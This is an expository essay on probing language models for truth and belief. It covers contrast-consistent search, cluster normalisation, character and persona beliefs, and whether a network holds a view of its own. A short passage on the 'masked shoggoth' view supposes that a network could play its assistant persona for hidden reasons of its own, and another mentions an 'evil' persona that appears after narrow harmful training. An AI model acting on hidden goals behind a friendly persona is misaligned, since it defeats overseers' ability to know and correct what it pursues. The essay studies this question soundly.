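If a distraction is visible in the prompts, one can sort the prompts by it and normalise each group separately. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) does this without having to know what the distraction is. The method averages the two activations in each contrast pair and clusters the averages. Within each cluster, it then subtracts the mean and rescales, separately for each of the two appended answers.

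In the four-activation example, the pair average is (0, a, 0, 0). Everything multiplied by s cancels because s is +1 in one half of the pair and −1 in the other. Only Alice's opinion is left, so the algorithm finds two clusters, one for each opinion.

In the cluster where Alice thinks the review is positive, the "positive" texts have activations (1, 1, 3, t), with an average of (1, 1, 3, 0). Subtracting this average leaves (0, 0, 0, t). The "negative" texts likewise become (0, 0, 0, −t), so the difference is (0, 0, 0, 2t). The other cluster gives the same result. Normalisation removes the match feature because it is constant for each appended answer within a cluster.

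The method assumes that the pair average contains no information about the correct answer. Laurito and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation and say that it seems to hold in practice. It would fail in the example if the network also had a fifth activation, equal to t, that recorded the review's sentiment regardless of the appended answer. The pair average would then be (0, a, 0, 0, t), the algorithm could find four clusters instead of two, and subtracting the mean within each cluster would remove the correct answer along with Alice's. This could happen with film reviews because the model can register a review's tone long before it reaches the appended word. The clustering doesn't distinguish the answer to keep from the one to remove, so the method works when the distraction is prominent enough to form clusters and the correct answer isn't.

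#### Results with Alice present

Laurito and colleagues repeated the film-review test on Mistral-7B, a 2023 model with about a tenth of Chinchilla's parameters. They trained 50 probes per condition and scored them on held-out reviews. They used ordinary normalisation on these reviews so that each probe had to work without cluster information. The table gives average truth accuracy.

| Distraction in the prompt | Method | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster normalisation |
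|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% |
| Alice's stated opinion | Top principal component | 68% | 69% |
| Random final word | CCS | 53% | 77% |
| Random final word | Top principal component | 51% | 81% |

Logistic regression, trained with labels, reached 85% with Alice's opinion and 94% with the random words.

The random words have the effect the example predicts. They dominate the activations under ordinary normalisation, the accuracy of both methods falls to about chance, and clustering raises it again. With Alice, clustering makes CCS much more accurate but hardly changes the accuracy of the principal component, which was already well above chance.

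The 56% truth accuracy could come from a CCS probe that tracks Alice's opinion or from one that guesses at random, since both would score near 50%. Only accuracy against Alice's opinion can distinguish them, because it would be 100% for the first and 50% for the second. Laurito and colleagues measured this and report that Alice's opinion influenced only a few of the CCS probes on Mistral-7B, even though most of the probes were near chance on the truth.

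This makes the improvement from 56% to 77% harder to interpret. Laurito and colleagues attribute it to removing Alice's opinion. But if few probes were tracking her opinion, clustering must also have corrected probes that had failed for some other reason, perhaps by removing other differences between the reviews. The principal component's 68% also fits with a weak Alice effect, since her opinion doesn't seem to have been what varied most in Mistral-7B.

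They also tested five other models from 2023 and 2024, with roughly 3 to 9 billion parameters. Alice's opinion often distracted the probes, though less than in the 2023 experiments. Clustering has a sound rationale and usually helped, but it made CCS worse on Phi-2, the smallest of the six models. Canavan and colleagues found that clustering made no appreciable difference when a professor gave the answer.

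#### The topic experiment did not replicate

A 2023 study found that almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave the anti-capitalist Alice's answer for company texts. Laurito and colleagues tried to reproduce this on three models and couldn't. On Mistral-7B, most CCS probes were highly accurate on company texts even with the anti-capitalist prompt. A few were near chance, and none were near 0%, the accuracy expected if a probe gave Alice's answers. The top principal component was right on every company text.

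Laurito and colleagues suspect that smaller models represent Alice's slant less cleanly than a 70-billion-parameter model does, which would explain the difference. They may be right, but their three models still picked up on the slant well enough to act on it. They also recorded how often each model's own completion named the correct topic.

| Model | Company texts, honest Alice | Company texts, anti-capitalist Alice | Other texts, honest Alice | Other texts, anti-capitalist Alice |
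|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 39% | 98% | 62% |
| Llama-3-8B | 97% | 17% | 98% | 53% |
| Phi-2 | 98% | 39% | 94% | 90% |

Llama-3-8B named the wrong topic for 83% of company texts, as Alice would have. Some of the drop in accuracy is confusion, because two of the models also got much worse on texts where Alice is honest. Mistral-7B's output was usually wrong, while most of its probes were right. CCS was designed to achieve this, and it happened with the prompt that was supposed to demonstrate its failure. This is only one prompt on small models, but it should temper any claim that unsupervised probes generally follow a character whose answer the prompt doesn't state.

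### Has the probe found a belief?

In the explicit test, a probe that predicts Alice's opinion has found something that behaves like sa. The algebra doesn't show what that number represents in the network. The network might represent Alice as holding a view and check each appended answer against it, it might only compare two words, or it might register whether the appended word was the one it predicted.

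Farquhar and colleagues concede in a footnote that they don't know whether the feature tracks the character's beliefs, and that a word match would explain the results equally well. Their prompts can't be used to tell these explanations apart, because in all three datasets Alice gives her answer in the same word or number that the researchers later append.

The random-word test is a reason to take the deflationary reading seriously. The probes found a combination of the random word and the appended answer, which passes the consistency test just as the match feature does, even though nobody in those prompts believes "Banana". A feature only has to be prominent and pass the consistency test for a probe to find it, so the feature a probe finds need not represent anyone's belief.

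CCS failed as a truth probe whichever of these readings is correct. The choice between them matters for the stronger conclusion people have drawn from the experiment, that unsupervised probes recover characters' beliefs.

#### Separating the readings when Alice states her answer

Two altered prompts would be enough to distinguish the three readings. The experimenter would train a probe on the original prompt, then apply it without retraining to one prompt in which Alice denies an answer and another in which she has a reputation for being wrong. The table shows which answer the probe should give under each reading.

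| Altered statement | Tracks Alice's opinion | Tracks identical words | Tracks the expected next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, an expert, is sure it is not positive | negative | positive | negative |
| Alice, who is always wrong, thinks it is positive | positive | positive | negative |

The last column assumes that the model takes Alice's reputation into account when it predicts text, which the experimenter could check from its output.

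The professor prompt of Canavan and colleagues is a partial test, since it already rules out identical words. But the drop in accuracy doesn't show that the probes reported the professor's answers. Probes can lose accuracy without reporting anyone's answers, as the Mistral-7B results show. Scoring the same probes against the professor's answers would test this with little extra work.

#### Separating the readings when she does not

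The topic experiment avoids word matching because Alice hasn't yet answered the final question. However, she doesn't believe the wrong topic is correct. In the anti-capitalist prompt, she recognises that a text is about a company and gives the other answer to avoid saying so. A probe for her beliefs would output the correct topic, so the CCS probes that output the wrong one were at best tracking what she would say.

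The probes may have been detecting accurate sentences rather than tracking Alice's opinion. The scored text ends in a sentence about what Alice says, so a probe that detected accurate sentences would also have given her answer every time.

A third possibility is that the network represents the topic, the correct choice and some combination of them with the appended answer. This could give a probe the same output without the network representing a person or the accuracy of the sentence. In the notation of the worked example, let c be −1 for company texts and +1 for all others. Alice's answer is then ct, the correct answer flipped for companies, so the match feature sa equals sct.

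Changing the prompt would separate these readings too. The table shows the answer each kind of probe should give for company texts, again using the weights it learned from the original anti-capitalist prompt.

| What the probe tracks | Anti-capitalist Alice, "Alice says…" | Anti-capitalist Alice, "The topic is…" | Honest Alice, "Alice says…" |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Alice believes | correct topic | correct topic | correct topic |
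| What Alice would say | wrong topic | wrong topic | correct topic |
| Whether the sentence is accurate | wrong topic | correct topic | correct topic |
| Correct answer, flipped for companies | wrong topic | wrong topic | wrong topic |

In the first column, which is the original experiment, three of the four readings give the same answer. The other two columns distinguish those three. Retraining the probe on each new prompt would spoil the comparison, because CCS might find a different feature each time. A probe can also fail on a new prompt just because the wording has changed, so its answers for company texts would be informative only if it stayed accurate on the other thirteen topics.

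## Why would a text predictor represent what many different people believe?

People with different beliefs write different text, so a model can predict text better if it works out who is writing and what that person thinks. This is a reason to expect a language model to represent beliefs like Alice's, even if the probes in the Alice experiments found something simpler. Experiments on small networks and large models give this argument some support, but they also suggest that a network often works out a person's belief when it needs that belief to predict the text, rather than keeping a separate feature for each person.

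### Prediction as a weighted sum

Suppose a text asks whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, which is a myth, and a model has to predict the answer. Two kinds of author might be replying. Doctors answer "no" 95% of the time and posters on a certain forum 30% of the time (the figures are invented). The best prediction combines the two, weighting each by how likely the text makes that author:

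P(next word | text) = Σ P(author | text) × P(next word | author, text)

The sum runs over everyone who could have written the text. If the page reads like a medical website, the probability that a doctor is writing might be 0.8, and the predictor gives "no" a probability of 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.82. If slang and capital letters lower the probability of a doctor to 0.2, the probability of "no" falls to 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.43, even though the correct answer is the same.

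Training penalises a model according to the probability it gave to the word that came next. The penalty, in bits, is −log₂ of that probability, so a higher probability means a smaller penalty. The table compares three predictors on equal numbers of the two kinds of page.

| What the predictor uses | "No" on a medical-looking page | "No" on a forum-looking page | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
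| The correct answer only | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.67 bits |
| How often people say "no" overall | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.95 bits |
| The likely author | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.83 bits |

The first predictor assumes every author is a doctor, so its loss is high whenever a forum poster says "yes". It does worse than a predictor that uses only how people tend to answer the arthritis question. A predictor that could always tell the two kinds of author apart would have a loss of 0.58 bits, so using the clues about the author more fully would improve predictions further. The correct answer is still worth representing because it helps predict what doctors say.

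An author's earlier statements are one of the clues, so one false statement makes another more likely. Suppose an author is equally likely to be a doctor or a forum poster, and answers "yes" to the knuckle question. Doctors answer "yes" 5% of the time and forum posters 70%, so the probability that the author is a doctor falls to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.70), or about 0.07. If the same rates hold for the next myth, the probability of a correct "no" drops from 0.625 to 0.34.

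Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, gives the example of a text that sets out the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Hardly anyone believes this, but a model can only continue the text plausibly by guessing what else such an author would believe. Andreas argues only that models sometimes form approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the author and of other people in the text, and that these representations affect what the model writes.

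*Simulators* (janus, 2022) emphasizes the difference between a model and the characters it produces. The essay compares the model to a law of physics and the characters to the things that obey it. Training rewards a model for being realistic, which includes predicting people's mistakes. A model that always had to say true things would be worse at fiction and at imitating celebrities on Twitter. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026) describes how later work extended this view to chatbots, treating the default assistant as one more character that further training selects and refines.

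The essay has no experiments, but it explains why a network can't simply choose from a fixed list of authors, as the formula might suggest. Most prompts never occurred in the training text, and language can describe endlessly many new people, so no network could store an entry for each of them. The sum describes ideal prediction, which a real network has to approximate without computing every term.

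### Networks trained on authors who disagree

Andreas tested the idea on an invented encyclopedia. One third of its authors believed one set of statements, one third believed another, and the rest believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. He generated 10,000 articles, each with ten statements by a single unnamed author, and trained a small network to predict them.

A linear probe trained with labels identified which kind of author had written an article from the network's activations at the fifth word or symbol, with 98% accuracy. Andreas then set the network's starting activations to their average over articles by the first kind of author, and its text matched that kind of author's beliefs 89% of the time. So the network had inferred the kind of author without being told to, and the inference affected what it wrote.

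The probe detected the kind of author, though, rather than the author's belief about any one statement. In this encyclopedia, the kind of author determines those beliefs, so the network could store only the kind and derive the beliefs from it.

Andreas points to a similar result in real text. A 2017 network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews developed a single unit whose value predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable, and fixing that unit at a high or low value controlled the sentiment of the reviews the network wrote. The network therefore had a separate feature for one of the author's attitudes. But sentiment affects nearly every word of a review, and few beliefs matter that much to prediction. Andreas stresses that such results cover only a narrow range of beliefs and intentions, useful for particular tasks.

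#### Why the truth might stand out

The sum over authors explains why a model would represent opinions. It doesn't explain why truth would form a single feature across subjects, since no author is right about everything and a doctor's reliability on arthritis says little about economics. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that truthful authors resemble one another in ways a model can detect, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. The model can then group them and expect an author who sounds like the group to be right on a new subject. (They call the group a persona, which is a different use of the word from the role a chatbot speaks in.)

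Joshi and colleagues' evidence from a real language model is suggestive but modest. They tested Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model from 2023, on questions that people often get wrong. A probe trained on Alpaca's activations from the question alone could predict whether its answer would be truthful with at most about 70% accuracy. Alpaca was untruthful on about 61% of the test questions, so always guessing "untruthful" would have done nearly as well. Joshi and colleagues think the probe was probably detecting the question's style or a false assumption in it.

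Further training had a larger effect. After training on truthful answers, the share of Alpaca's answers that were truthful rose from 39% to 74% on questions factually unrelated to the training questions. After training on untruthful answers, it fell to 10%. Some of the rise may come from a shortcut, since "no" is often the right answer in this set. On a second set of misconceptions, truthful training moved the share only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error, while untruthful training lowered it to 31%.

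The most direct evidence comes from a toy experiment in which Joshi and colleagues trained a small network on arithmetic equations, each labelled with an author's name. Each operator had a true and a false meaning. If these were addition and subtraction, applying the operator to 3 and 2 gave 5 or 1, depending on which meaning the author used. Some authors nearly always used the true meanings, and others the false ones.

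The researchers then chose an operator that four of the authors had never used in training and probed the activations just before the answer. Probes recovered the true answer with 92–100% accuracy and the false one with 79–96%. Control probes for the answer to an unrelated operation reached only 48% and 25%. Probes found both answers whether the author was usually truthful or usually not, so the network apparently computed both and then output the one that fit the author.

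This is close to the weighted sum, but the network represented only two answers for the seven authors, one for each meaning of the operator, and used the author's name to choose between them. People who would say the same thing can therefore share a feature. The experiment also made the task easier than real text does, because it explicitly named the author and made the true and false answers about equally hard to compute.

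### What a character in a story believes

The Alice prompts stated her opinion, so a model could track it by copying a word. Researchers have also tested large models on stories that never state what a character believes. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. If she doesn't see it, "the milk pitcher contains almond milk" is true in the story, but Noor believes it is false.

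Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, gave Mistral-7B-Instruct, a 2023 model, such stories, each followed by a statement like the one about almond milk. They used labeled examples to train two kinds of linear probe, one to predict whether the statement was true in the story and one to predict whether the main character believed it. Each probe read a single attention head, a component that carries information from one part of the text to another.

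The best probe for truth in the story was 97.8% accurate, and the best for the character's belief was 78.3% accurate. Probes on most attention heads predicted the character's belief no better than chance.

The best probes' 78.3% is only about three points above the 75% baseline that Zhu and colleagues tested them against. Noor believes the statement when it is true and she saw the swap, or when it is false and she didn't see the swap. As with the exclusive-ors in Marks's data, a linear probe could reach 75% even if the model didn't represent that combination.

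Changing the activations gave stronger evidence. The researchers shifted the activations of 16 of the model's attention heads along directions taken from the probes while it answered questions about what the character believed. The table gives the model's accuracy.

| Direction of the push | Character saw the change | Character missed the change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% |
| Random | 97% | 33% |
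| Towards "the character believes it" | 96% | 30% |
| Away from "it is true in the story" | 84% | 49% |
| Towards "the character believes it and it is false" | 85% | 66% |

Without any push, the model usually answered according to the facts of the story, even when the character couldn't have known them. The last push doubled its accuracy on those stories. Accuracy on the other stories fell only to 85%, which suggests that the push didn't simply make the model favour whichever answer contradicts the facts, since that should have made accuracy there collapse. The same directions also raised accuracy from 64% to 71% on a set of stories written differently.

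The second model, DeepSeek-7B, is a weaker case. The push raised its accuracy from 47% to 74% when the character missed the change, but lowered it from 73% to 63% when the character saw it. The share of stories it got right in both versions rose only from 37% to 38%.

#### Whose belief is the "self"?

For the "self" in their title, Zhu and colleagues took the label from the standpoint of an all-knowing spectator, who knows what is in the pitcher because the story says so. They treat that spectator's belief as the model's own because the model is given the full story. But a probe for this belief reports what is true in the story, so it doesn't help identify what the model itself holds true. If a story said the earth was flat, the spectator would believe it, and the experiment can't show whether the model also represented that as false. The results support a distinction between the facts of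 a story and a character's mistaken picture of them, but leave open whether the network has a view outside the story.

The facts of the story were also much easier to read than Noor's belief. On Chinchilla, by contrast, Alice's opinion was more prominent than the review's sentiment. The prompts could explain the difference, since a model has to work out Noor's belief from what she did and didn't see.

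### How separate are the beliefs?

A network that kept each person's beliefs separate could play someone who had never heard of a product without using what it had stored about that product. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five models from the GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 families. The prompts described people who knew little about a field, added that the person had never heard of a certain item, and asked for a rating from 1 to 7.

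To tell whether stored knowledge was affecting the ratings, they paired each real item with a similar-looking invented one, such as psyllium husk with "Psyllyer humb". They discarded any invented name that one of the models claimed to recognise. A model that fully suppressed its knowledge should rate the two about the same.

In a separate check on two of the models, with 96 questions per model, the simulated people never claimed to know a real item. But the simulated people rated real items with a good record 0.32 points higher on average than the invented items paired with them, and the difference was positive for all five models.

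Real items with a bad record differed from invented ones by only 0.08 points on average, because two opposite results nearly cancelled out. For household chemicals and food additives, where the rating scale measured the harm on record fairly directly, the real items scored 0.36 points lower than the invented ones. For companies and civic organisations, where the scale was less direct, they scored 0.44 points higher. Lee and colleagues suggest that information about whether an item exists and information about what it is like may both be leaking into the scores, though they noticed this split only after seeing the data.

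The leak is small compared with the results when the models played experts who were free to use what they knew, where ratings of good and bad items differed by at least 2.8 points. It may not be entirely a leak of knowledge, because real and invented names differ as words, and a person who had never heard of psyllium husk might still find it the more convincing name. The study, by researchers at a company called Dalpha, has no human ratings for comparison and didn't look inside the models. But it casts doubt on whether telling a model to play an ignorant character keeps everything else the network has stored out of that character's answers.

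Evidence from activations also points to a shared store. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) found that prompting Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures changed its statements but barely moved a truth probe's readings.

### A useful belief need not have a lasting feature

Training scores a network on the probability it outputs, not on how it computes that probability. In the knuckle example, the probability of "no" is 0.30 + 0.65w, where w is the chance that a doctor is writing. A network could predict as well as the full sum by using one number for how medical the text sounds and a rule for how that number affects the answer, without representing what doctors or forum posters think about arthritis. Separate rules like this take up more of the network's capacity as the number of questions grows, so some general representation of belief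 seems likely. But this argument doesn't establish what form that representation takes, or that Alice, Noor and every other character each have their own direction.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, found a different arrangement in models larger and newer than Mistral-7B. They studied instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-70B, Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B. They gave the models stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, then asked what one of the characters believes a container holds.

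They conclude that the network marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. It stores the marks of each drink's character and container at the word for that drink. To answer a question about a character and a container, the network uses their marks to find the matching drink's position, then retrieves the word from that position. In stories where one character can watch the other, another mark lets the network add what the watcher has seen.

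An experiment on Llama-3-70B shows the intermediate step. In the original story, the right answer was coffee, the second drink mentioned. A second story reversed the order of the characters and used different drinks, and its right answer was tea, the first drink mentioned. The researchers copied the activations at the last position of the second prompt into the same position of the original.

Copying activations from a layer after the 56th made the model answer "tea", so by then the activations held the drink itself. Copying from layers 34 to 52 made it answer "beer", which was the first drink in the original story but not the right answer for either story. At those layers the activations held something like "the first drink mentioned", which the model then looked up in the original story.

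So for much of the computation, nothing at the last position recorded which drink the character believed was in the container. The model assembled the belief when the question required it. Prakash and colleagues suggest this is efficient because a model processes a story before the question appears, so it is better to store the pieces for later use than to work out every possible answer in advance. They tested only short, regular stories whose questions the models answered correctly, and a model may handle a long conversation or a famous person's known opinions differently.

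CCS reads the activations at the last word of each text, so it can find a character's belief only if the network represents that belief there. The explicit Alice prompt makes this likely because it states her opinion and then asks for one. If a prompt mentions a dozen people in passing, the network is less likely to represent all their opinions at the last word.

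## Does the network have a view of its own?

Nobody has shown that a network has a view of its own, and researchers disagree about what would count as showing it. Some think a network trained to predict text contains only simulated speakers. Others expect it to contain a single estimate of the facts that is used to simulate all of them. Still others attribute beliefs only to the persona a chatbot adopts. A truth probe would have a different target in each case. The evidence so far suggests that characters share much of the information a network has stored about the world, but that information is not necessarily a belief held by the network or by any character.

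### Nothing but simulated speakers

When the researchers behind the Alice experiments discussed their results on a forum in 2023, a commenter objected to their use of Chinchilla, a base model. The commenter argued that training had shaped Chinchilla to imitate how people produce text, so it had no secret knowledge of its own for a probe to find. The closest thing would be an average of what people think about a question, before the network adjusts it to the kind of person who is writing.

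In the knuckle example, authors overall answered "no" 62.5% of the time. If the commenter was right, researchers should probe for a number that stays near 62.5% on both medical-looking and forum-looking pages while the model's output changes. The commenter suggested looking about halfway through the layers. In Chinchilla, Alice's opinion was the most prominent feature at every layer the researchers examined, though a less prominent average could also have been present.

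The commenter soon withdrew the word "averaged", after another reader pointed out that a concept of truth would help a network predict text. The commenter agreed that a large network could work out something useful if the training text contained enough evidence for it, even if no person had. But the commenter still doubted that a network stores facts and common beliefs in recognisably different ways, because vampire lore helps to predict a vampire novel much as chemistry helps to predict a chemistry textbook.

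If the network's internal estimate matched the evidence on questions most people get wrong, that would count against the idea that the estimate is an average of people's views. It would not rule out simulation, because the network might be simulating an expert who knows the right answers.

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan made a broader version of the objection in 2022, arguing that a language model can't really know anything because it only predicts sequences. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproducing, yet people track the truth in some domains because doing so helps them reproduce. The analogy shows only that a text predictor could track the truth, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that language models may not.

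The commenter allowed that a model might develop something like a view if further training made it speak consistently as one kind of assistant. One of the 2023 researchers replied that they had originally hoped to study how coherent beliefs develop as training turns a model into an agent, but ran into problems with CCS first. They chose Chinchilla for practical reasons. The researcher called the lack of agent-like models a significant limitation of the results, but still expected models trained as agents to contain simulated knowledge.

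That prediction is plausible, since an assistant has to anticipate what its users believe. If it is right, training a model as an agent might give the model a view of its own for a probe to find, but leave in place other views that the probe could find instead.

### One estimate behind many speakers

The reader who defended a concept of truth gave the example of a story in which a mother bakes cookies and her children all say they want to eat the ones in the kitchen. They don't know that their father has already eaten them. A good predictor would predict that the children find no cookies, but a network that relied only on their beliefs would predict that they find some.

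A sceptic could say that the network is tracking what the storyteller believes. The reader replied that the network would then need a separate notion of reality for every kind of storyteller, and for every story within a story. It would be simpler to keep one picture of the world and store everything else as small differences from it, since even in most fantasy novels water is wet and fire burns.

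As a made-up example, suppose there are 1,000 kinds of author and 10,000 questions. Storing every answer separately takes 10 million entries. If each kind of author differs from the shared answers on 2% of the questions, storing 10,000 shared answers and 200,000 exceptions takes 210,000 entries.

But the shared answer that takes the least space to store is the most common one, which may be wrong. If 700 of the 1,000 kinds of author believe a myth, storing the myth requires 300 exceptions and storing the truth requires 700. A network that saves space would therefore store something close to common opinion. Storing the truth is worth the extra exceptions only if it helps to predict other text, such as what happens when someone tests the myth. In the story, the children's belief stops being a good guide as soon as they open the kitchen door. So we should expect a shared estimate to be most accurate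 on subjects where mistakes have consequences that people write about.

A probe for this estimate would need to find a feature that reads the same whoever is speaking and that the network uses to predict what each speaker will say. Evidence against a candidate feature would include readings that reverse with the speaker, or an experiment in which reversing the feature changes only one well-informed speaker's answer. If the network uses the same estimate to predict the answers of doctors, textbooks and science journalists, those answers should change together. A forum poster's answer might not change, because the network could have stored the poster's mistake as an exception.

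The evidence is mixed. The product ratings and the truth-probe readings of Sturgeon and colleagues both fit a shared estimate. But the small network trained on authors who disagreed about arithmetic computed both the true and the false answer, whoever the author was. A large network might do the same for a well-known controversy, and then neither answer would obviously be the network's own.

### A view that belongs to a persona

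*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) compares a chatbot to an improvising performer. The language model maintains what the paper calls a "superposition of simulacra", a distribution over all the characters who fit the conversation so far, whereas an actor in a scripted play has studied one character in advance.

This makes a probe's output harder to interpret. A reading of 0.6 could mean that the model is playing one character who is 60% sure, or that 60% of the weight is on characters certain the statement is true and 40% on characters certain it is false. An experimenter could distinguish the two by letting the model continue the text many times and probing each continuation after a few sentences. If there were several characters, the readings should split into a group near 1 and a group near 0.

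In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply a similar idea to the assistants that companies such as Anthropic, the essay's publisher, build from language models. They call the character that further training selects and refines "the Assistant". They consider it "fraught" to attribute beliefs to the language model but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, just as a reader can discuss what characters in a story believe.

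Researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and afterwards it also stated that the United States had 38 states. Marks and colleagues, who use this as an example, explain that someone who uses those names probably lives in the nineteenth century, so the training raised the probability that the network assigns to the Assistant living then too.

This example suggests a test. After the training, a probe for the Assistant's belief should favour 38 states, while a probe for a shared estimate of the facts should still favour 50. If every truth-like feature in the network stayed at 50 while the Assistant kept saying 38, it would be hard to argue that the Assistant believed there were 38 states rather than just saying so.

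#### Is anything left over outside the persona?

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the persona explains, and they contrast two extreme views. On the "operating system" view, the network is like a simulation engine that has no aims beyond working out what the Assistant would probably do. On the "masked shoggoth" view, named after a monster from horror fiction, the network is an agent that plays the Assistant for reasons of its own. If the second view is right, a probe that recovered only the Assistant's beliefs would miss the agent's beliefs, which matter most for safety.

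Marks and colleagues say that accurate prediction requires knowledge of the world, so the persona view is compatible with the simulation engine having one estimate of the facts that it uses for every character. Supporters of the view can deny that this estimate is a belief, because the engine doesn't act on it for any purpose of its own. The disagreement is partly about what to call the estimate and partly about the factual question of whether anything other than a persona uses it to pursue a goal.

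#### One conversation or many?

Attributing the belief to a character doesn't settle how many believers there are. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers (2025) argues that we talk to "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs". A system has a quasi-belief if attributing the belief to it makes good sense of its behaviour, whether or not it has a real one. Chalmers attributes these states to a virtual entity tied to a conversation, not to the model or the hardware.

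*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) summarises his reasons. A model behaves too differently in different contexts for one set of beliefs to describe it, and its weights don't change during a conversation. The hardware is also a poor candidate for having beliefs, because servers in three different states might handle successive messages in one conversation while also handling other people's messages.

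On this view, a probe has to read each conversation separately. If one user tells a chatbot that a company has gone bankrupt and another convincingly tells it the opposite, the same weights can support two incompatible beliefs at once. A probe that gave the same reading in both conversations would have found something stored in the model rather than either belief.

Beckmann and Butlin propose two further candidates, both based on personas, which they define as stable profiles of beliefs, values and traits that a model can return to. The first is a mind that lasts as long as a single persona is speaking in a single conversation. The second is a mind that is present in every conversation in which a given model adopts that persona. They think there is some evidence for three personas: the usual assistant, an "evil" one that can appear after narrow training on harmful examples, and one called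 Aura that claims to be conscious.

They also ran two small experiments on Qwen 3 32B, which they describe as preliminary. In one, after a conversation had led the model into the Aura persona, they shifted the stored activations from its earlier replies by about 15% along a direction associated with the assistant. When asked "who are you?", the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" ten times out of ten without the shift, and a language model every time with it. The persona therefore depends partly on stored activations from earlier replies. This is evidence about which character speaks, but it doesn't show what that character takes to be true.

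In the other experiment, keeping the model's replies in the assistant persona barely changed its position along the same direction while it processed the user's messages. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that the model uses the direction to represent the user during those messages. If they are right, a probe for the persona's beliefs should read activations from words the persona produces. A probe applied to a statement in the user's message might instead read the network's prediction of the user's beliefs.

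#### What would count against the persona view?

According to Beckmann and Butlin, features that play the role of beliefs and change with the persona would support the view, while features that stay the same across personas would tend to undermine it. They cite one result on each side. Lampinen and colleagues found in 2026 that a direction separating true claims from false ones depended on the persona, but Sturgeon and colleagues found that such directions stayed largely intact for the historical figures they studied.

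Beckmann and Butlin reconcile the two by treating a historical figure as a shallow role that the assistant persona plays. Shallow roles may well differ from full personas, but this distinction could make the view impossible to refute. If a character counted as a full persona only when truth features followed it, no result could show that personas lack their own beliefs. Beckmann and Butlin do give criteria that don't depend on truth features. A model tends to fall into a persona without instructions and resists leaving it. A fair test would choose personas by those criteria before looking at any truth feature.

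### What a state has to do to count as a belief

It is also possible that neither the network nor the persona believes anything. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) treats what chatbots say as a kind of make-believe. On such an account, a truth probe could still be useful because it would read information that the network carries, but it would be a mistake to look for a believer.

Whether the network has a view of its own depends on what a belief requires. Representationalist philosophers require a particular kind of internal state. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes it as a state that carries information, has content that can be true or false, can cause things to happen and plays a certain role in the system. Interpretationists require only that attributing beliefs and desires to the system predicts its behaviour well enough.

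Herrmann and Levinstein take the internal approach. They argue that the usual ways of measuring human beliefs work badly on language models, because a model can't collect the payout from a bet and the payout may not motivate it. But researchers can inspect and alter everything inside the network. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for a belief-like representation, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. The table applies them to the match feature, which recorded whether the appended answer matched Alice's.

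| Criterion | What it requires | Does the match feature meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is right about things the model should be able to judge | No, because Alice was right only half the time |
| Coherence | It respects logical relations between statements | Yes for negation, otherwise unknown |
| Uniformity | It works the same way across subjects | Unknown |
| Use | The network relies on it to produce output | Unknown |

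CCS tests only one part of coherence. The other criteria would rule out many of the irrelevant features it finds, but they don't establish whose belief a feature represents. A feature for what a knowledgeable doctor would say could be accurate, coherent and uniform across medical questions, and the network would use it whenever a doctor was speaking. To show that it was the network's own view, an experimenter would need to find that the network also used it when someone else was speaking.

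#### Predicting behaviour from a single number

Smolin and Wilder (2026) take the behavioural approach in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave each model 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which condition in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. For each case, they asked for three probability judgements and thirteen decisions, some framed as bets.

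If the model has a belief about a case, one number z between 0 and 1 should predict all sixteen answers. For a yes-or-no decision j, Smolin and Wilder assume that

logit P(yes) = α + β × logit(z)

where logit(z) is the logarithm of z/(1 − z), and α and β are constants fitted for that decision, with β above zero. For example, suppose β is 2 and α is 2.77 for the decision to test a patient. The model would then choose the test 16% of the time when z is 0.1, 50% of the time when z is 0.2 and 88% of the time when z is 0.4. The researchers estimated z from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest.

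The most capable models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, were highly predictable. The predictions put cases in the right order about 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. For the best models, asking directly for a probability recovered more than 90% of the full estimate's predictive power.

Weaker models were much less coherent. On this approach, if a single number can't predict a model's answers, that counts against attributing a belief to it. Chinchilla and the T5 models are older than any of the models in this study, so they may have had a less coherent view for a probe to find.

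Smolin and Wilder also tested whether the belief belonged to the model or to a particular run of it. They had Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2 each reason about a case in five separate runs, and asked for a probability several times after the reasoning in each run. About half the variation in the answers to a given case came from differences between runs. Answers from one run helped predict another run's answers, but answers from the same run generally predicted them better. So part of the belief seems to be stored in the weights, and part develops during the conversation.

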